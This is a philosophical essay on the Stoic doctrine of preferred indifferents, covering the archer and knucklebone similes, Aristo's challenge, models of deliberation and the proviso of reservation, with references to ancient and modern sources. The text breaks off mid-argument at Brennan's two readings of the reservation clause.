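# Preferred indifferents and the Stoic archer: trying hard for results one does not count as good

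## Virtue as the only good, and the things the Stoics called indifferent

Stoicism is a school of Greek and Roman philosophy that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE. Its central ethical doctrine is that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. Health, money, reputation and life itself are neither, and the Stoics called such things indifferent. They still taught that a sensible person will normally look after her health, earn a living and try to stay alive.

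Ancient critics thought these two teachings were incompatible, and scholars still disagree about whether they are. Many readers know the problem from Cicero's *De Finibus* (*On Ends*, 45 BCE; Loeb translation, 1931), which describes an archer who does everything he can to hit the mark although hitting it is not his ultimate end.

### The people and the texts

The argument over indifferents ran for about five hundred years, and most of the names below come back more than once.

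| Person | Date | Part in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Zeno of Citium | founded the school c. 300 BCE | coined the term "preferred" |
| Aristo | 3rd century BCE | Zeno's student; denied that any indifferent is preferred |
| Chrysippus | head of the school c. 230–206 BCE | built the doctrine into a system |
| Diogenes of Babylon | head until the mid-2nd century BCE | defined the end of life as reasoning well in selection |
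| Carneades | 2nd century BCE | the school's sharpest critic, from Plato's Academy, by then sceptical |
| Antipater of Tarsus | 2nd century BCE | succeeded Diogenes; answered Carneades at length |
| Cicero | 1st century BCE | Roman statesman; put both sides into Latin |
| Seneca | 1st century CE | Stoic; adviser to the emperor Nero |
| Epictetus | exiled from Rome in 93 CE | Stoic and former slave; his student Arrian wrote down his teaching |
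| Plutarch | 1st–2nd century CE | Platonist; wrote tracts against the Stoics |
| Alexander of Aphrodisias | late 2nd century CE | Aristotelian commentator and critic |

Very little of this account comes from the writings of the people who invented the doctrine. Chrysippus reportedly wrote more than 150 works, but only fragments remain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*. The Stoic books that survive complete are late, chiefly those of Seneca, Epictetus and the emperor Marcus Aurelius. They are first-hand, but they give the technical theory only in passing. Historians therefore take the theory from compilers such as Stobaeus, who made a large anthology, and Diogenes Laertius, a biographer of philosophers probably of the third century CE (no relation to Diogenes of Babylon). They also rely on Plutarch and Alexander, opponents who reported Stoic views in order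 to refute them. Cicero was not a Stoic either, but he is a fairer witness. In Book 3 of *On Ends* he has the Roman senator Cato, a convinced Stoic, present the Stoic view, and he saves his own reply for Book 4. Even so, Jacob Klein, in *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents*, suspects that the later sources absorbed enough of the Academy's polemic to distort what Chrysippus taught.

Ancient compilers can also be unreliable. Diogenes Laertius reports in *Vitae philosophorum* (Hicks translation, 1925) that Posidonius, a Stoic of the first century BCE, counted wealth and health as goods. But in Letter 87, Seneca credits Posidonius with an argument that they are not goods, because they produce no greatness, confidence or calm in the soul. Simon Shogry's *Seneca on Moral Improvement through Dialectical Study* sets out that argument premise by premise. Seneca is probably the better guide here, because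 he lived much closer to Posidonius's time and gives his reasoning, while Diogenes gives only a one-sentence report.

### Happiness as the end, virtue as the skill

Greek philosophers used the word *eudaimonia*, which translators render as "happiness", for a life that goes well as a whole, not for a mood. The Stoics made it the end, or *telos*, the goal for which everything else is rightly done and which nobody pursues for the sake of anything else. A man takes his medicine to get well, for example, and on this view he ultimately wants to get well in order to live well. Klein calls the position rational eudaimonism, roughly the thesis that all of a person's reasons for acting go back to that person's own happiness. This thesis leaves no room for a second, independent goal.

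The schools agreed on most of this but disagreed about what happiness consists in. Aristotle's followers, the Peripatetics, said it was virtuous activity together with a decent supply of health, money and friends, while the Stoics said it was virtue alone.

The Stoics defined the end in a series of formulas, which the University of Vermont's *The Final End* collects. Zeno said "living in agreement". Cleanthes, his successor, added "with nature", and Chrysippus spelled this out as living by experience of what happens by nature. "Nature" covers both human nature and the order of the universe, which they took to be the work of a divine reason. Diogenes of Babylon later defined the end as reasoning well in selecting things that accord with nature, such as health, and rejecting their opposites. Including these things in the definition of the end gave the critics something to object to.

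Virtue, for a Stoic, is stable practical knowledge of how to live. Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoics defined wisdom as knowledge of what is good and evil, and treated the vices as forms of ignorance. Such knowledge works like a skill, and in Cicero, Cato likens it to acting and dancing rather than to medicine and seamanship. A ship's captain is trying to reach a harbour, whereas a dancer who has danced well has no further result to wait for. In the same way, a wise person who judges and acts correctly has already done all that living well requires. The Stoics accepted the extreme implication that a virtuous person under torture on the rack is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their view, exactly as happy as before the torture began.

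The Stoics' short proofs that virtue is the only good, and that it is enough for happiness, are not very convincing. Cato argues that whatever is good is praiseworthy and whatever is praiseworthy is morally honourable, so whatever is good is morally honourable. He knows that opponents will reject the first premise, so he argues that what is good is desirable, what is desirable is pleasing, and people esteem what is pleasing and therefore approve and praise it. But the step from pleasing to praiseworthy fails, because most people want good eyesight and enjoy having it without supposing that anyone deserves praise for it. Another proof, preserved by Diogenes Laertius, starts from magnanimity, the strength of mind that lifts a person above whatever happens. If this one part of virtue can raise us above everything, then the whole of virtue must be enough for happiness. But a person can rise above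 a real loss, so the inference is circular. Diogenes adds that Posidonius and his teacher Panaetius disagreed and said that happiness also needs health, strength and some means of living, though the report about Posidonius is open to doubt.

### The argument from use

A better argument predates the Stoic school. In Plato's *Euthydemus* (Lamb translation, 1924), Socrates asks the young Cleinias how people can prosper. They start with the ordinary answer, that we prosper by having many good things, and list wealth, health, good looks, good birth, talents and honours, then the virtues and wisdom. Socrates then challenges this list.

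Socrates says that possessing things does no good unless we use them. A carpenter with all the tools and wood he needs gains nothing from them if he does no carpentry. The use must also be right, because someone who uses a thing wrongly does more harm than someone who leaves it alone. Carpenters use their tools and wood rightly because they know carpentry, and using wealth and health rightly also takes knowledge. Socrates concludes that a fool is better off poor and weak, because with money, strength and high position he does more, makes more mistakes and ends up more miserable.

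Diogenes Laertius reports a short Stoic argument: a thing that people can use both well and badly is not good. People can use wealth and health both well and badly, so neither is a good.

The obvious reply is that this proves much less. A thug uses physical strength to rob people and a nurse uses it to lift patients, so one could say that strength is bad in the thug and good in the nurse. Strength would then be a conditional good, good provided that something else (here wisdom) is in place. Socrates even says in Plato's text that under wisdom's guidance such things are "greater goods" than their opposites. A moment later, though, he concludes that nothing except wisdom is good and nothing except ignorance bad. Plato doesn't reconcile the two statements, and interpreters disagree about them. *Socrates the stoic?*, a paper on the dialogue, defends the Stoic reading, on which Socrates means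 the final statement literally.

To reach "not good at all", the Stoics need a premise that excludes conditional goods. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. If a thing is good, it benefits whoever has it, always and by its own nature.
2. Wealth and health sometimes do harm, namely when someone uses them badly.
3. Therefore wealth and health are not good.

The conclusion now follows if line 1 is true. The Stoics supported that line with an analogy to heat. Just as what is hot warms and does not chill, what is good benefits and does not injure. Diogenes Laertius attributes to Plato a set of definitions with almost the same principle: evil is what always harms, good is its opposite, and whatever sometimes helps and sometimes harms is indifferent.

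A Peripatetic could object to line 1 by pointing to medicines, which cure people who have the disease and may poison people who do not. We still say that the drug is good for the patient. A Stoic can answer that the credit belongs to wisdom, because the nurse's strength would be dangerous without it, whereas a wise nurse who lacked strength would find some other way to act well. This is a decent answer about the nurse's own conduct, but the patient did need lifting, and that took strength. To deny that this was a benefit, the Stoic must use the school's special sense of "benefit", which is to set someone in motion, or keep them going, in accordance with virtue. Katja Vogt argues in *The Good is Benefit* that the Stoics meant their account of the good as benefit to capture a notion that everybody already has. That is plausible for the basic link between good and benefit, but much less plausible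 for the narrow definition of benefit, since anyone who thinks recovery from pneumonia benefits the patient has already rejected it.

The argument from use therefore shows that health is not unconditionally good. To conclude that health is not good at all, one must also accept the Stoic notion of benefit or already believe that happiness consists in virtue. Seneca seems to have recognized that the school's arguments in general had this limit. His Letter 87 includes several more against counting wealth as a good, among them that pimps and gladiator-trainers can have it and that the gifts of fortune do not make anyone a good person. Shogry reads Seneca as using such arguments to strengthen the resolve of people who already leaned towards Stoicism but kept lapsing, without expecting to convert rival philosophers.

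The Stoics also had a motive for rejecting the conditional view. If virtue turned health into a good, a virtuous person who fell ill would lose something good, and a healthy sage would be happier than a sick one. Bailly, in *Some challenges to the Stoic specification of the end*, treats this vulnerability to luck as the Stoics' main worry. That worry explains why they wanted line 1, but it isn't evidence that line 1 is true.

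The Stoics held that this argument does not apply to virtue itself, because virtue cannot be misused. They would deny that a daring burglar has courage, since they thought anyone who has one virtue has them all, and a brave person must therefore also be just. They were consistent about other mental assets, listing natural ability and skill, which can serve bad ends, among the indifferents.

### Preferred, dispreferred and wholly indifferent

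"Indifferent" had two senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. In the broad sense it means making no contribution to happiness or misery. In the narrow sense it means giving no one any reason to go for a thing or avoid it. The examples of the narrow sense are whether the number of hairs on your head is odd or even, and whether you hold your finger straight or bent. These are wholly indifferent. Health is indifferent only in the broad sense, and it does attract us. The broad class therefore contains preferred things, which accord with nature, and dispreferred things, which go against it, as well as the trivia. Diogenes Laertius sorts the examples like this:

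| | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | natural ability, skill, moral improvement | lack of ability, lack of skill |
| Body | life, health, strength, sound organs, beauty | death, disease, weakness, mutilation |
| External things | wealth, fame, noble birth | poverty, ignominy, low birth |

"Preferred" translates *proēgmenon*, though some scholars would rather say "promoted" because, as Klein notes, the Greek implies nothing about what a person happens to prefer. Zeno took the word from court life. Cicero has him say that nobody at a royal court calls the king promoted, only the officials ranked just below him. Some things are preferred for their own sake, some for what they bring, like money, and some for both reasons, like health, which is natural in itself as well as useful. The Stoics disagreed about reputation. Chrysippus and Diogenes of Babylon said that apart from its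 usefulness it was not worth stretching out a finger for. Their successors, responding to criticism from Carneades, conceded that a decent person wants the good opinion of parents and friends for its own sake, but they still classed reputation as preferred, not as a good.

The Stoics used two distinctions to separate preferred things from goods. Preferred things have *value* (*axia*), specifically selective value, which is a reason to take them rather than leave them, but only virtue and what shares in it are *good*. Likewise, a person *selects* health but *chooses* virtue, because choice in the strict Stoic sense applies only to the good. English translations do not always follow this usage. In the Loeb Cicero, hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired", where "chosen" stands for selection and "desired" for choice.

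The Stoics tied selection to conduct through the idea of an *appropriate action* (*kathēkon*), an action that has a reasonable justification. Looking after your health and honouring your parents are appropriate actions, and giving up your property can be one in special circumstances. The agent need not be virtuous, so a fool who sees a doctor about a fever acts appropriately.

Cicero's Cato argues that if wisdom and health were both objects of choice, the two together would be more worth choosing than wisdom alone. But health merely has value, and wisdom plus health is worth no more than wisdom by itself. He compares health's contribution to a lamp in sunlight, a drop of honey in the Aegean, a sixpence added to the fortune of Croesus, and one step on the road to India. In Book 4, in a passage that Bailly quotes, Cicero answers that a penny lost among Croesus's riches is still part of them.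 Cicero is right about that comparison, because a sixpence is the same kind of thing as the fortune and adds a tiny amount to it. Cato needs a difference in kind, which he illustrates better elsewhere in Book 3, where he says that we recognise honey as sweet by its own flavour and not by comparing it with other things. On this account, no increase in a thing's selective value makes it good.

### No degrees, and no advantage in lasting longer

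This kind of goodness does not come in degrees either. A stick is either straight or crooked, the Stoics said, and a person is either just or unjust. A man a hundred furlongs from the town of Canopus and a man one furlong away are equally not in Canopus. Cicero writes that someone drowning just below the surface can no more breathe than someone on the sea bed, and that a puppy about to open its eyes is as blind as one born that morning. So people who have made progress towards virtue are as unhappy as people who have made none, which is why the Stoics counted "moral improvement" as a preferred indifferent. Seneca put himself among those who had made some progress. In Letter 87 he admitted that he blushed when grander travellers passed his farm cart, and he took the blush as proof that he had not got far enough. Cato allows that virtue, though it cannot increase, can spread over a wider field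 of action.

Cato applies the same reasoning to time, arguing that happiness is no more worth having if it lasts for decades than if it lasts briefly. He compares it to a shoe. If the merit of a shoe is to fit the foot, then many shoes are no better than few in that respect, and large ones are no better than small. He anticipates the objection that long wisdom must be better than short wisdom, just as long health is better than short health. He replies that the value of health depends on how long it lasts, but the value of virtue depends on its being right for the occasion, and that one might as well claim an easy childbirth would be better if it went on longer.

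The childbirth example shows only that some things are no better for lasting longer. Whether virtue is one of them depends on whether living well is like getting something right, which a person has either done or not done, or like an activity that a person could reasonably want more of. The Stoics' account of virtue as correct judgement and action committed them to the first view. On this view, a wise woman of thirty who falls seriously ill will select treatment, take it on schedule and hope to recover, but forty more years would not make her life any happier.

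## How a Stoic decides between things that are indifferent

### Aristo's challenge and Chrysippus' reply

A sick woman who selects treatment needs a reason to choose it over no treatment. Aristo of Chios, a student of Zeno who later opened his own school, thought that health and sickness in themselves give her none. He agreed that virtue is the only good, and he concluded that everything between virtue and vice is equally indifferent. He said that calling health "preferred" is calling it good under another name. He compared the wise person to an actor who plays King Agamemnon or the common soldier Thersites equally well.

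The sceptic Sextus Empiricus preserves Aristo's main argument. Suppose a tyrant forces all healthy men into a service that will kill them, and lets the sick go. A wise man would then choose sickness over health. Aristo inferred that neither is preferred by nature, and that the right choice depends on the circumstances each time.

Aristo's example shows that health is not always the thing to take, but the other Stoics never said it was. White (1990), in *Stoic Values*, compares their judgements about what is preferred or appropriate to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie judgements, which hold for a type of thing in general but can be overturned by further facts in a particular case. The example also seems to need a ranking of the kind Aristo denied. The wise man takes sickness because the sick will survive, and someone who ranked living no higher than dying would have no reason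 to avoid the tyrant's service.

Chrysippus had a more general reply, which scholars usually assign to his polemic against Aristo. Plutarch quotes him in *On Common Conceptions* asking what he could take as "duty's principle and virtue's matter" if he abandoned nature and what accords with it. "Matter" here means what a skill works on, as a carpenter works on wood.

For the Stoics, a person exercises virtue, the knowledge of how to live, by choosing correctly. For one choice to be correct and another mistaken, the options must differ in some relevant way. They can't differ in goodness, because treatment and no treatment, or one job and another, are not goods. The difference also can't be that a virtuous person would take one option and not the other, since the virtuous person still has to work out which to take. So the indifferents themselves must differ in some other way. If they didn't,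 a wise person would have no basis for choosing, and virtue, the only good, would have no content.

So the Stoics needed the ranking for their account of virtue itself. Some scholars have suggested that the school first treated everything except virtue as equal and grudgingly added the ranking after critics complained that the theory gave ordinary people no guidance. White considers the evidence for this change very weak.

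By ranking indifferent things, the Stoics also exposed themselves to the charge that they were treating such things as goods. Plutarch replied to Chrysippus that Aristotle and Plato's successors had also started from nature, but were entitled to because they counted natural things as goods. He compared the Stoics to people who keep leaping off the ground and tumbling back onto it. Cicero has an imaginary Zeno say that there is no difference between the intermediate things, then explain that he means no difference with regard to virtue and vice. Cicero asks who ever thought otherwise. His joke about the terminology is fair, but it doesn't refute Chrysippus' argument, which requires only that health and sickness really differ and that happiness does not depend on which of them a person gets.

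### From a ranking to an action

The Stoic ranking of indifferents starts from how animals behave. In Cicero, Cato says that a creature is attached to itself from birth, and so to whatever preserves its constitution, and that it recoils from whatever threatens to destroy it. What preserves a creature accords with its nature. An adult has to make the same distinction in more complicated cases.

A Stoic whose surgeon offers to amputate his gangrenous foot would start by identifying what accords with nature: staying alive, having sound limbs, and being free of pain. By default he would keep the foot, because the Stoics considered maiming oneself, like giving away one's property, appropriate only in special circumstances. He would then have to ask whether his case is an exception.

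Next he weighs the options. In one Stoic sense, "value" was the price an experienced judge would set in an exchange, for instance so much wheat for so much barley, with a mule thrown in. The University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196* lecture notes quote this definition from Diogenes Laertius. It suggests that enough of one indifferent can make up for the lack of another, but it gives no exchange rates. The man judges that living with one foot is worth more than probably dying with two.

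He then arrives at the thought that letting the surgeon cut is appropriate. In Stoic psychology this thought is at first only an impression, a way the situation strikes him, and he must assent to it before he can act. Chrysippus and Antipater argued at length against the Academy that nobody acts without assent. Klein points out that seeing something as preferred is not enough to produce an impulse, because a person must assent to the thought that an action is appropriate. The thought that something is indifferent would not move a person either. Tad Brennan's article *Reservation in Stoic Ethics* gives the example of someone who thinks that a poison is a dispreferred indifferent "of such a sort that I should avoid it". The poison's great disvalue prompts the impulse.

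Finally, the impulse follows his assent, and he holds out his foot. If anyone asks why, he can give a reasonable defence, citing his life and his limbs.

A sage with the same gangrene would also have the foot amputated. As White explains, an onlooker could not tell the two actions apart, because they differ only in the agent's state of mind. The sage understands how this action fits with everything else there is reason to do, and would choose correctly in any other case too. In Cicero's example, returning a deposit is an appropriate action, and it becomes a right action when done "in the just manner", which only a sage can do. According to the Vermont notes, the sage also has a second impulse after selecting correctly, recognising the selection as virtuous and welcoming it as good.

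### The knucklebone

In Cicero, Cato uses a game of dice to explain how preferred things can bear on the end without being part of it. He supposes that our end is to throw a knucklebone so that it lands upright. A bone that lands upright then has something "preferred" in relation to this end, and one that lands any other way has the reverse, yet how the bone lands is no part of the end. Preferred things likewise relate to the end of life but do not belong to its nature.

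The comparison puzzles modern readers, partly because they don't know how Roman knucklebones worked. Hook and Stephens (1996), in *The Simile of the Talus in Cicero, De Finibus 3.54*, explain that a knucklebone had four marked sides, two narrower than the others, and stood "upright" when it rested on a narrow one. It could land upright for a moment and then topple. They suggest imagining a film of the throw cut into single frames. The last frame before the bone settles still shows a moving bone, and so differs in kind from the final position. They take the simile to mean that all indifferents are impermanent, like the positions of a tumbling bone.

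Landing upright is not a small amount of standing upright, so the comparison illustrates a difference in kind, which the sixpence added to Croesus' fortune did not. But impermanence can't be what makes health indifferent, since the Stoics would say that a sage who stayed healthy for life was no happier for it. The image is also misleading because a bone that lands upright is presumably more likely to stay upright, while the Stoics denied that health makes anyone more likely to be virtuous.

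### Three models of deliberation

Weighing indifferents is fairly easy when the choice affects only the agent, but harder when the agent can do better by making someone else do worse. Brennan's *The Stoic Life* (2005) distinguishes several models of how a Stoic should deliberate in such cases, and the Vermont notes follow it closely.

He calls the first model *Salva Virtute*, "with virtue preserved". It rests on a sentence in Cicero's *On Duties* that describes the Stoic end as always conforming to virtue, and selecting other natural things if they do not conflict with it. The agent weighs indifferents, but only within the limits set by virtue. The second model, *Indifferents-Only*, rests on Book 3 of *On Ends*, where Cato says that all our deliberations are directed at the intermediate things. In this model, the agent does not consider virtue when deliberating.

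The third model is *No Shoving*. Cicero reports in *On Duties* that Chrysippus compared life to a footrace. A runner should try as hard as he can to win, but he must not trip or push his competitors. Likewise, people may go after what they need in life but may not take it from somebody else.

Suppose a merchant is selling a boat whose hull is rotten below the waterline, and the buyer has not noticed. The boat would fetch 1,000 drachmas if it were sound and is worth 600 as it is. Let 100 drachmas count as one unit of selective value. If the merchant tells the buyer, she gets 6 and the buyer, who pays a fair price, neither gains nor loses, so the total is 6. If she keeps quiet, she gets 10, but the buyer loses 4 by overpaying and, say, another 5 through the risk of sinking, so the total is 1.

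In one variation, the buyer is certain to find the rot before sailing but cannot get the money back, so there is no risk of sinking. In another, the merchant also needs the extra money to pay a doctor for her sick child, which adds 3 to the value of keeping quiet.

| Case | Tell the buyer | Keep quiet | Keep quiet, less 20 for taking from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat may sink | 6 | 1 | −19 |
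| The buyer will find the rot in harbour | 6 | 6 | −14 |
| The same, and the merchant has a sick child | 6 | 9 | −11 |

On *Salva Virtute*, the merchant first asks whether silence would be unjust. If it would, she tells the buyer, whatever the numbers. If not, she may keep quiet and take her 10. But only a sage could be relied on to answer that first question, and according to Reydams-Schils, in *The Stoic Life*, a review of Brennan's book, the usual Stoic line was that there had been no sages or very few. The Vermont notes set the model aside because the merchant has no sage to consult. That seems too quick, since an ordinary merchant can have a fair idea that cheating is unjust without having a sage's certainty. Her real difficulty is explaining *why* it is unjust, because the natural answer is that the buyer loses money and may drown, and those are indifferents.

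On *Indifferents-Only*, the result depends on whose indifferents the seller counts. If she counts only her own, silence is worth 10 and speaking up is worth 6, so she says nothing, and Stoic ethics seems to endorse sharp dealing. If she counts the buyer's too, she speaks up in the first case. In the second case the options tie, because the overpayment only moves money from one person to the other. In the third, she stays silent, because silence totals 9 and speaking up totals 6. So counting both people's indifferents does not reliably rule out fraud.

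Under *No Shoving*, she may not enrich herself at the buyer's expense in any of the three cases. Her child's illness is a misfortune, but Cicero says people must bear their own disadvantages rather than deprive someone else. He reasons that taking from others for one's own gain destroys human society, and is therefore more contrary to nature than poverty, pain or death. Brennan argues that this rule is still about indifferents. It concerns justice in property, agreements and community life, which differs from the justice that forms part of a sage's mind.

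This led Brennan to a final version, *Naturalness-Only*, in which the agent goes back to weighing but gives harm to the community a very large weight. The last column of the table uses an arbitrary penalty of 20. The weight cannot be infinite, since Cicero allows an exception. Someone whose survival would greatly benefit the community may take what they need from a person who is of no use to it, provided they do it for the community's sake.

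The footrace settles the merchant's case less neatly than the table suggests. A runner who notices a rival's sandal strap coming loose and says nothing has not tripped anyone. Whether the silent merchant has pushed the buyer or only outrun him depends on the rules of the race, which the Stoics took partly from convention. Cato says that a theatre is open to everyone, yet the seat a spectator occupies is rightly called that spectator's own. Where custom leaves it to buyers to inspect what they buy, silence about the price might be fair. Silence about a hull that may drown someone is harder to excuse, because *On Duties* also says that justice requires doing no harm and serving the common interest.

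### Does virtue motivate anything?

Rachel Barney's article "A Puzzle in Stoic Ethics" (2003) raises a problem for all these models, which Mikes summarises in a 2008 review, *Tad Brennan, The Stoic Life*. If virtue is pure rationality, it can be present in any action, and nothing about the action's content reveals it. It is then hard to see how virtue could move someone to do one thing rather than another. Yet the Stoics praised just and unselfish behaviour as though it could. Barney concluded that the theory is indeterminate on this point, and perhaps constructively ambiguous. Mikes thinks this amounts to a charge of incoherence.

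Brennan argues that virtue consists in the firmness of the sage's judgements about indifferents and does not work as a separate motive, even in a sage. *The Stoic Life* (2006), a review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, draws out the attractive consequence that people never have to give up their interests for the sake of virtue, though they often have to for the sake of the community.

Mikes objects that virtue is knowledge, so it must be knowledge of something and cannot be mere fixity. People who are still learning can also want to complete their knowledge, and then the good does motivate them even though they don't yet have it. He also asks how anyone could rank the welfare of many above their own without some standard that isn't itself an indifferent. Brennan can answer that humans are social by nature, which is a fact about nature, not virtue. But humans are also attached to themselves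 by nature, and the fact that they are social does not by itself determine which attachment the merchant should put first. Cicero says he should put the social one first, and the Stoics needed an argument for that.

Reydams-Schils doubts that there were two rival models. She finds living according to nature, virtue and the selection of indifferents in both of Cicero's passages, with a different emphasis in each. Her reading is a sensible warning against relying too heavily on single sentences from Cicero, who was paraphrasing Greek, but the merchant still needs to know what to weigh when deciding. Brennan has changed his mind about some of this. In the abstract of a 2014 article, listed on PhilPeople, he says that Klein's rival proposal, on which indifferents serve as evidence of what is appropriate, is very plausible.

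### The decision to leave life

The Stoics applied the same reasoning to suicide. Cato says in *On Ends* that it is appropriate to stay alive when most of what a person has accords with nature, and to depart when the opposite is true or expected. This judgment doesn't count happiness or misery, so a wise person may rightly leave life while perfectly happy, and a fool may rightly remain in it while miserable. Suppose a sage's friendships count for 5 and incurable pain for −9. The total is −4, so the sage has reason to go. A fool with good health and a family might have a total of 8, and so has reason to stay.

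This is the best evidence for leaving virtue out of deliberation, but it does not show that agents should count only their own indifferents. Diogenes Laertius reports that the wise will also give up their lives for their country or their friends, and a sage who does so may be in excellent health. In Cicero's shipwreck case, a fool has got hold of a plank, and a sage strong enough to take it must not, because that would be unjust. Both cases fit a model in which other people's losses carry great weight.

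Plutarch thought this calculation absurd. On this view, he complained, a man who has every good and lacks nothing for happiness ought to kill himself because he is missing something indifferent, while a man who has nothing good and never will ought to go on living. He compares the Stoics' treatment of virtue to that of a dog said to be king of an Ethiopian tribe. The dog has the title and the honours, but men do the governing. Likewise, he says, the Stoics call virtue the only good but decide whether to live or die by weighing indifferents.

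Chrysippus replied, in a passage Plutarch quotes, that life must be measured by what accords with nature and what is contrary to it, not by goods and evils. The Stoics held that happiness does not grow by lasting longer, so another ten years would add nothing to the sage's happiness, and by the same reasoning ten more years of folly would not deepen the fool's misery. That leaves only the indifferents to compare when choosing between staying alive and dying. A Stoic can still say that virtue governs the choice, because weighing the indifferents is an exercise of virtue, just as a judge uses her competence to weigh the evidence but does not count that competence as evidence.

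This is a good answer if one accepts the premise about time, but Plutarch has evidence that the Stoics did not always accept it. He quotes a Stoic remark that wisdom is useless to someone who acquires it just before being shipwrecked or thrown off a cliff. If a few minutes of wisdom are useless, then duration matters, and a sage who leaves life early gives something up.

Chrysippus also said that it is better to live as a fool than not to live, even for someone who will never become wise, because we ought to live with reason. Plutarch objected that this would make lacking reason worse than folly, which Stoics consider the worst thing. Chrysippus may have meant only that the power of reason is a natural possession with great selective value. In that case, a Stoic would weigh it alongside health and sight, and severe enough pain could still outweigh it.

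Plutarch's most damaging report concerns people who would stay alive but lose their wisdom. According to him, the Stoics said that Heraclitus, who had dropsy, and Pherecydes, who was infested with lice, ought to have given up their virtue to be cured, if that had been possible. They also imagined Circe offering Odysseus two potions, one that would make him a fool and another that would turn him into an ass but leave him wise, and they said he should drink the first. Plutarch was hostile to the Stoics, and the manuscripts have a gap in the middle of the sentence about Circe. But if the report is right, the argument about time does not help the Stoics here, because Odysseus would go on living either way. He would be giving up the only good to keep a human shape, so a Stoic who kept to the doctrine should have told him to become the ass.

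## Trying for a result without desiring it: impulse and reservation

A Stoic can decide what to pursue by weighing indifferents, but she then has to act on that decision. A merchant who decides to ship grain from Alexandria to Athens has to hire a captain, caulk the hull and leave before the autumn storms. The Stoics thought she should do all this energetically but without desiring the profit, because profit is not good and, in their view, to desire something is to believe that it is good. They therefore had to explain what other motive would lead her to load the ship, and what happens to that motive if the ship never arrives.

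### Assent, and the mistake in desire

The Stoics placed responsibility for an action in assent, the second of the three steps that lead to it (impression, assent and impulse). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people looking at a thick slice of carrot cake. Both have the same stimulus, but one gobbles up the cake and the other picks at it for a few hours. Chrysippus compared such people to a cylinder and a cone on a slope. The same push starts them both, but their shapes make the cylinder roll straight and the cone spin off to one side. Similarly, an impression starts the process, but a person's character determines whether she assents.

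The Stoics denied that the adult mind has any non-rational part, so they couldn't say, as Plato and Aristotle could, that a glutton knows better but is overcome by appetite. On the Stoic view, a glutton who eats cake has judged that eating it is the appropriate thing to do, and changing what he wants requires changing what he believes. Some Stoics explained apparent inner conflict as rapid switching between opposed judgements.

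Desire in the strict sense (*orexis*) is the belief that having something would benefit you. Only virtue does that, so anyone who desires profit believes something false. The Stoics built their theory of the passions on this point. A passion typically combines a mistake about value with a judgement that some reaction is appropriate, and there are four main kinds:

| | Expected | Present |
|---|---|---|
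| Believed to be good | appetite | delight |
| Believed to be bad | fear | distress |

An ordinary merchant could feel any of the four passions on one trip. She longs for the profit, dreads the storm, and ends up elated in Athens or miserable on the beach. The Stoics would trace these passions to her belief that money and survival are good and their opposites bad.

One difficulty is that people seem able to want things they don't believe are good. Someone who is giving up cigarettes can crave one all afternoon without thinking that it would benefit her. Rapid switching describes this poorly. The Stoics had a better answer once they recognised "pre-emotions", feelings that arise without assent and that even a sage may have. They could class the craving as one of these until she reaches for the packet. But this concedes that something very like desire can occur without a false judgement, so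 they can claim only that it can't move her to act until she assents.

### What moves a Stoic instead

The Stoic merchant selects the profit, judging it appropriate to pursue, but does not desire it. Tad Brennan, in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics*, describes every Stoic impulse as a belief that is also a command to oneself. Wanting dinner tonight, for example, is also telling oneself "Eat dinner tonight!" The merchant's selection is therefore already a command to load the ship.

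Scholars disagree about whether such a judgement is enough. In *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics*, Klein argues that it is not, against Brennan and Brad Inwood, whose *Ethics and Human Action in Early Stoicism* (1985) shaped the modern discussion. Klein thinks that a more general belief about what is good lies behind every judgement that an action is appropriate. A man who believes that money is good may judge it appropriate to invest it, to bury it, or to get it by graft. Each judgement sets off a particular action, but his belief about money explains why he keeps making judgements of this sort. A good Stoic's motivation has the same structure, but her general belief is the true one that virtue benefits her, and she judges that acting well requires her to sail this week.

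Epictetus told beginners to give up desire altogether for the time being, yet he still expected them to wash, eat and do their jobs. This seems to be a problem for Klein, but beginners could still act from a belief about what is bad, namely their own faults, because Epictetus let them keep aversion. He told them to redirect it from sickness, poverty and death to what is contrary to nature and within their own control. Klein's reading seems to me the better one, since a bare judgement that sailing is "the thing to do" doesn't explain why the merchant cares about doing the thing to do. If Klein is right, she desires to act well and merely selects the profit, as a Stoic doctor would select the patient's recovery.

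### The proviso

The Stoics also advised people to pursue uncertain results with *reservation* (*hupexairesis*), the proviso "unless something prevents it". Brennan counts only six Stoic passages that use the Greek word: two from Epictetus, three from Marcus Aurelius and one from Stobaeus. None explains exactly what a reservation is, so scholars rely on Seneca, who uses the Latin *exceptio* and gives examples.

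In *On Benefits* (4.34), Seneca writes that the sage approaches everything with the reservation "if nothing intervenes to impede". Fools are confident that fortune has promised them success, whereas the sage has considered both possibilities. A few chapters later, Seneca applies the idea to promises. He will go to a dinner he has promised to attend even if it is freezing, but not if it is snowing, and he will stand bail for a friend, but not for an unlimited sum. *On Tranquillity* (13) has the same kind of clause without the word "reservation": "I shall sail, if nothing occurs". It attaches similar clauses to becoming praetor (a senior Roman magistrate) and to succeeding in business. Seneca adds that the sage is exempt from human errors, though not from human accidents.

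Chrysippus seems to have expressed a related thought almost three centuries before Seneca, in a saying that Epictetus preserves (*Discourses* 2.6.9). As long as the future is unclear to him, Chrysippus says, he holds to whatever is better suited to getting the things that accord with nature, because God made him disposed to select them. But if he knew that he was fated to be ill now, he would have an impulse towards illness, just as a foot, if it had a mind, would have an impulse to get muddy.

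The foot gets muddy because its owner has somewhere to go, and Chrysippus thought that a person's illness may likewise serve a rational purpose of the universe. His conclusion depends on this premise. Someone who doubts that a providential mind arranges events can still see that striving for health is useless once illness is certain. That gives her a reason to stop striving, but no reason to seek the illness.

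### Where the proviso belongs

Inwood proposed that the proviso is part of what the agent assents to. For example, she assents to "it is fitting that I should be healthy, unless it goes against Zeus' plan". This reading is attractive because nothing can frustrate her impulse. If she stays healthy, she has what she wanted, and if she falls ill, Zeus planned otherwise and the proviso allowed for that.

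Brennan replies by asking where exactly the clause goes. He tests a more definite version of the view than Inwood had committed himself to, and finds two possibilities:

1. (It is fitting that I sail), unless something interferes.
2. It is fitting that (I sail, unless something interferes).

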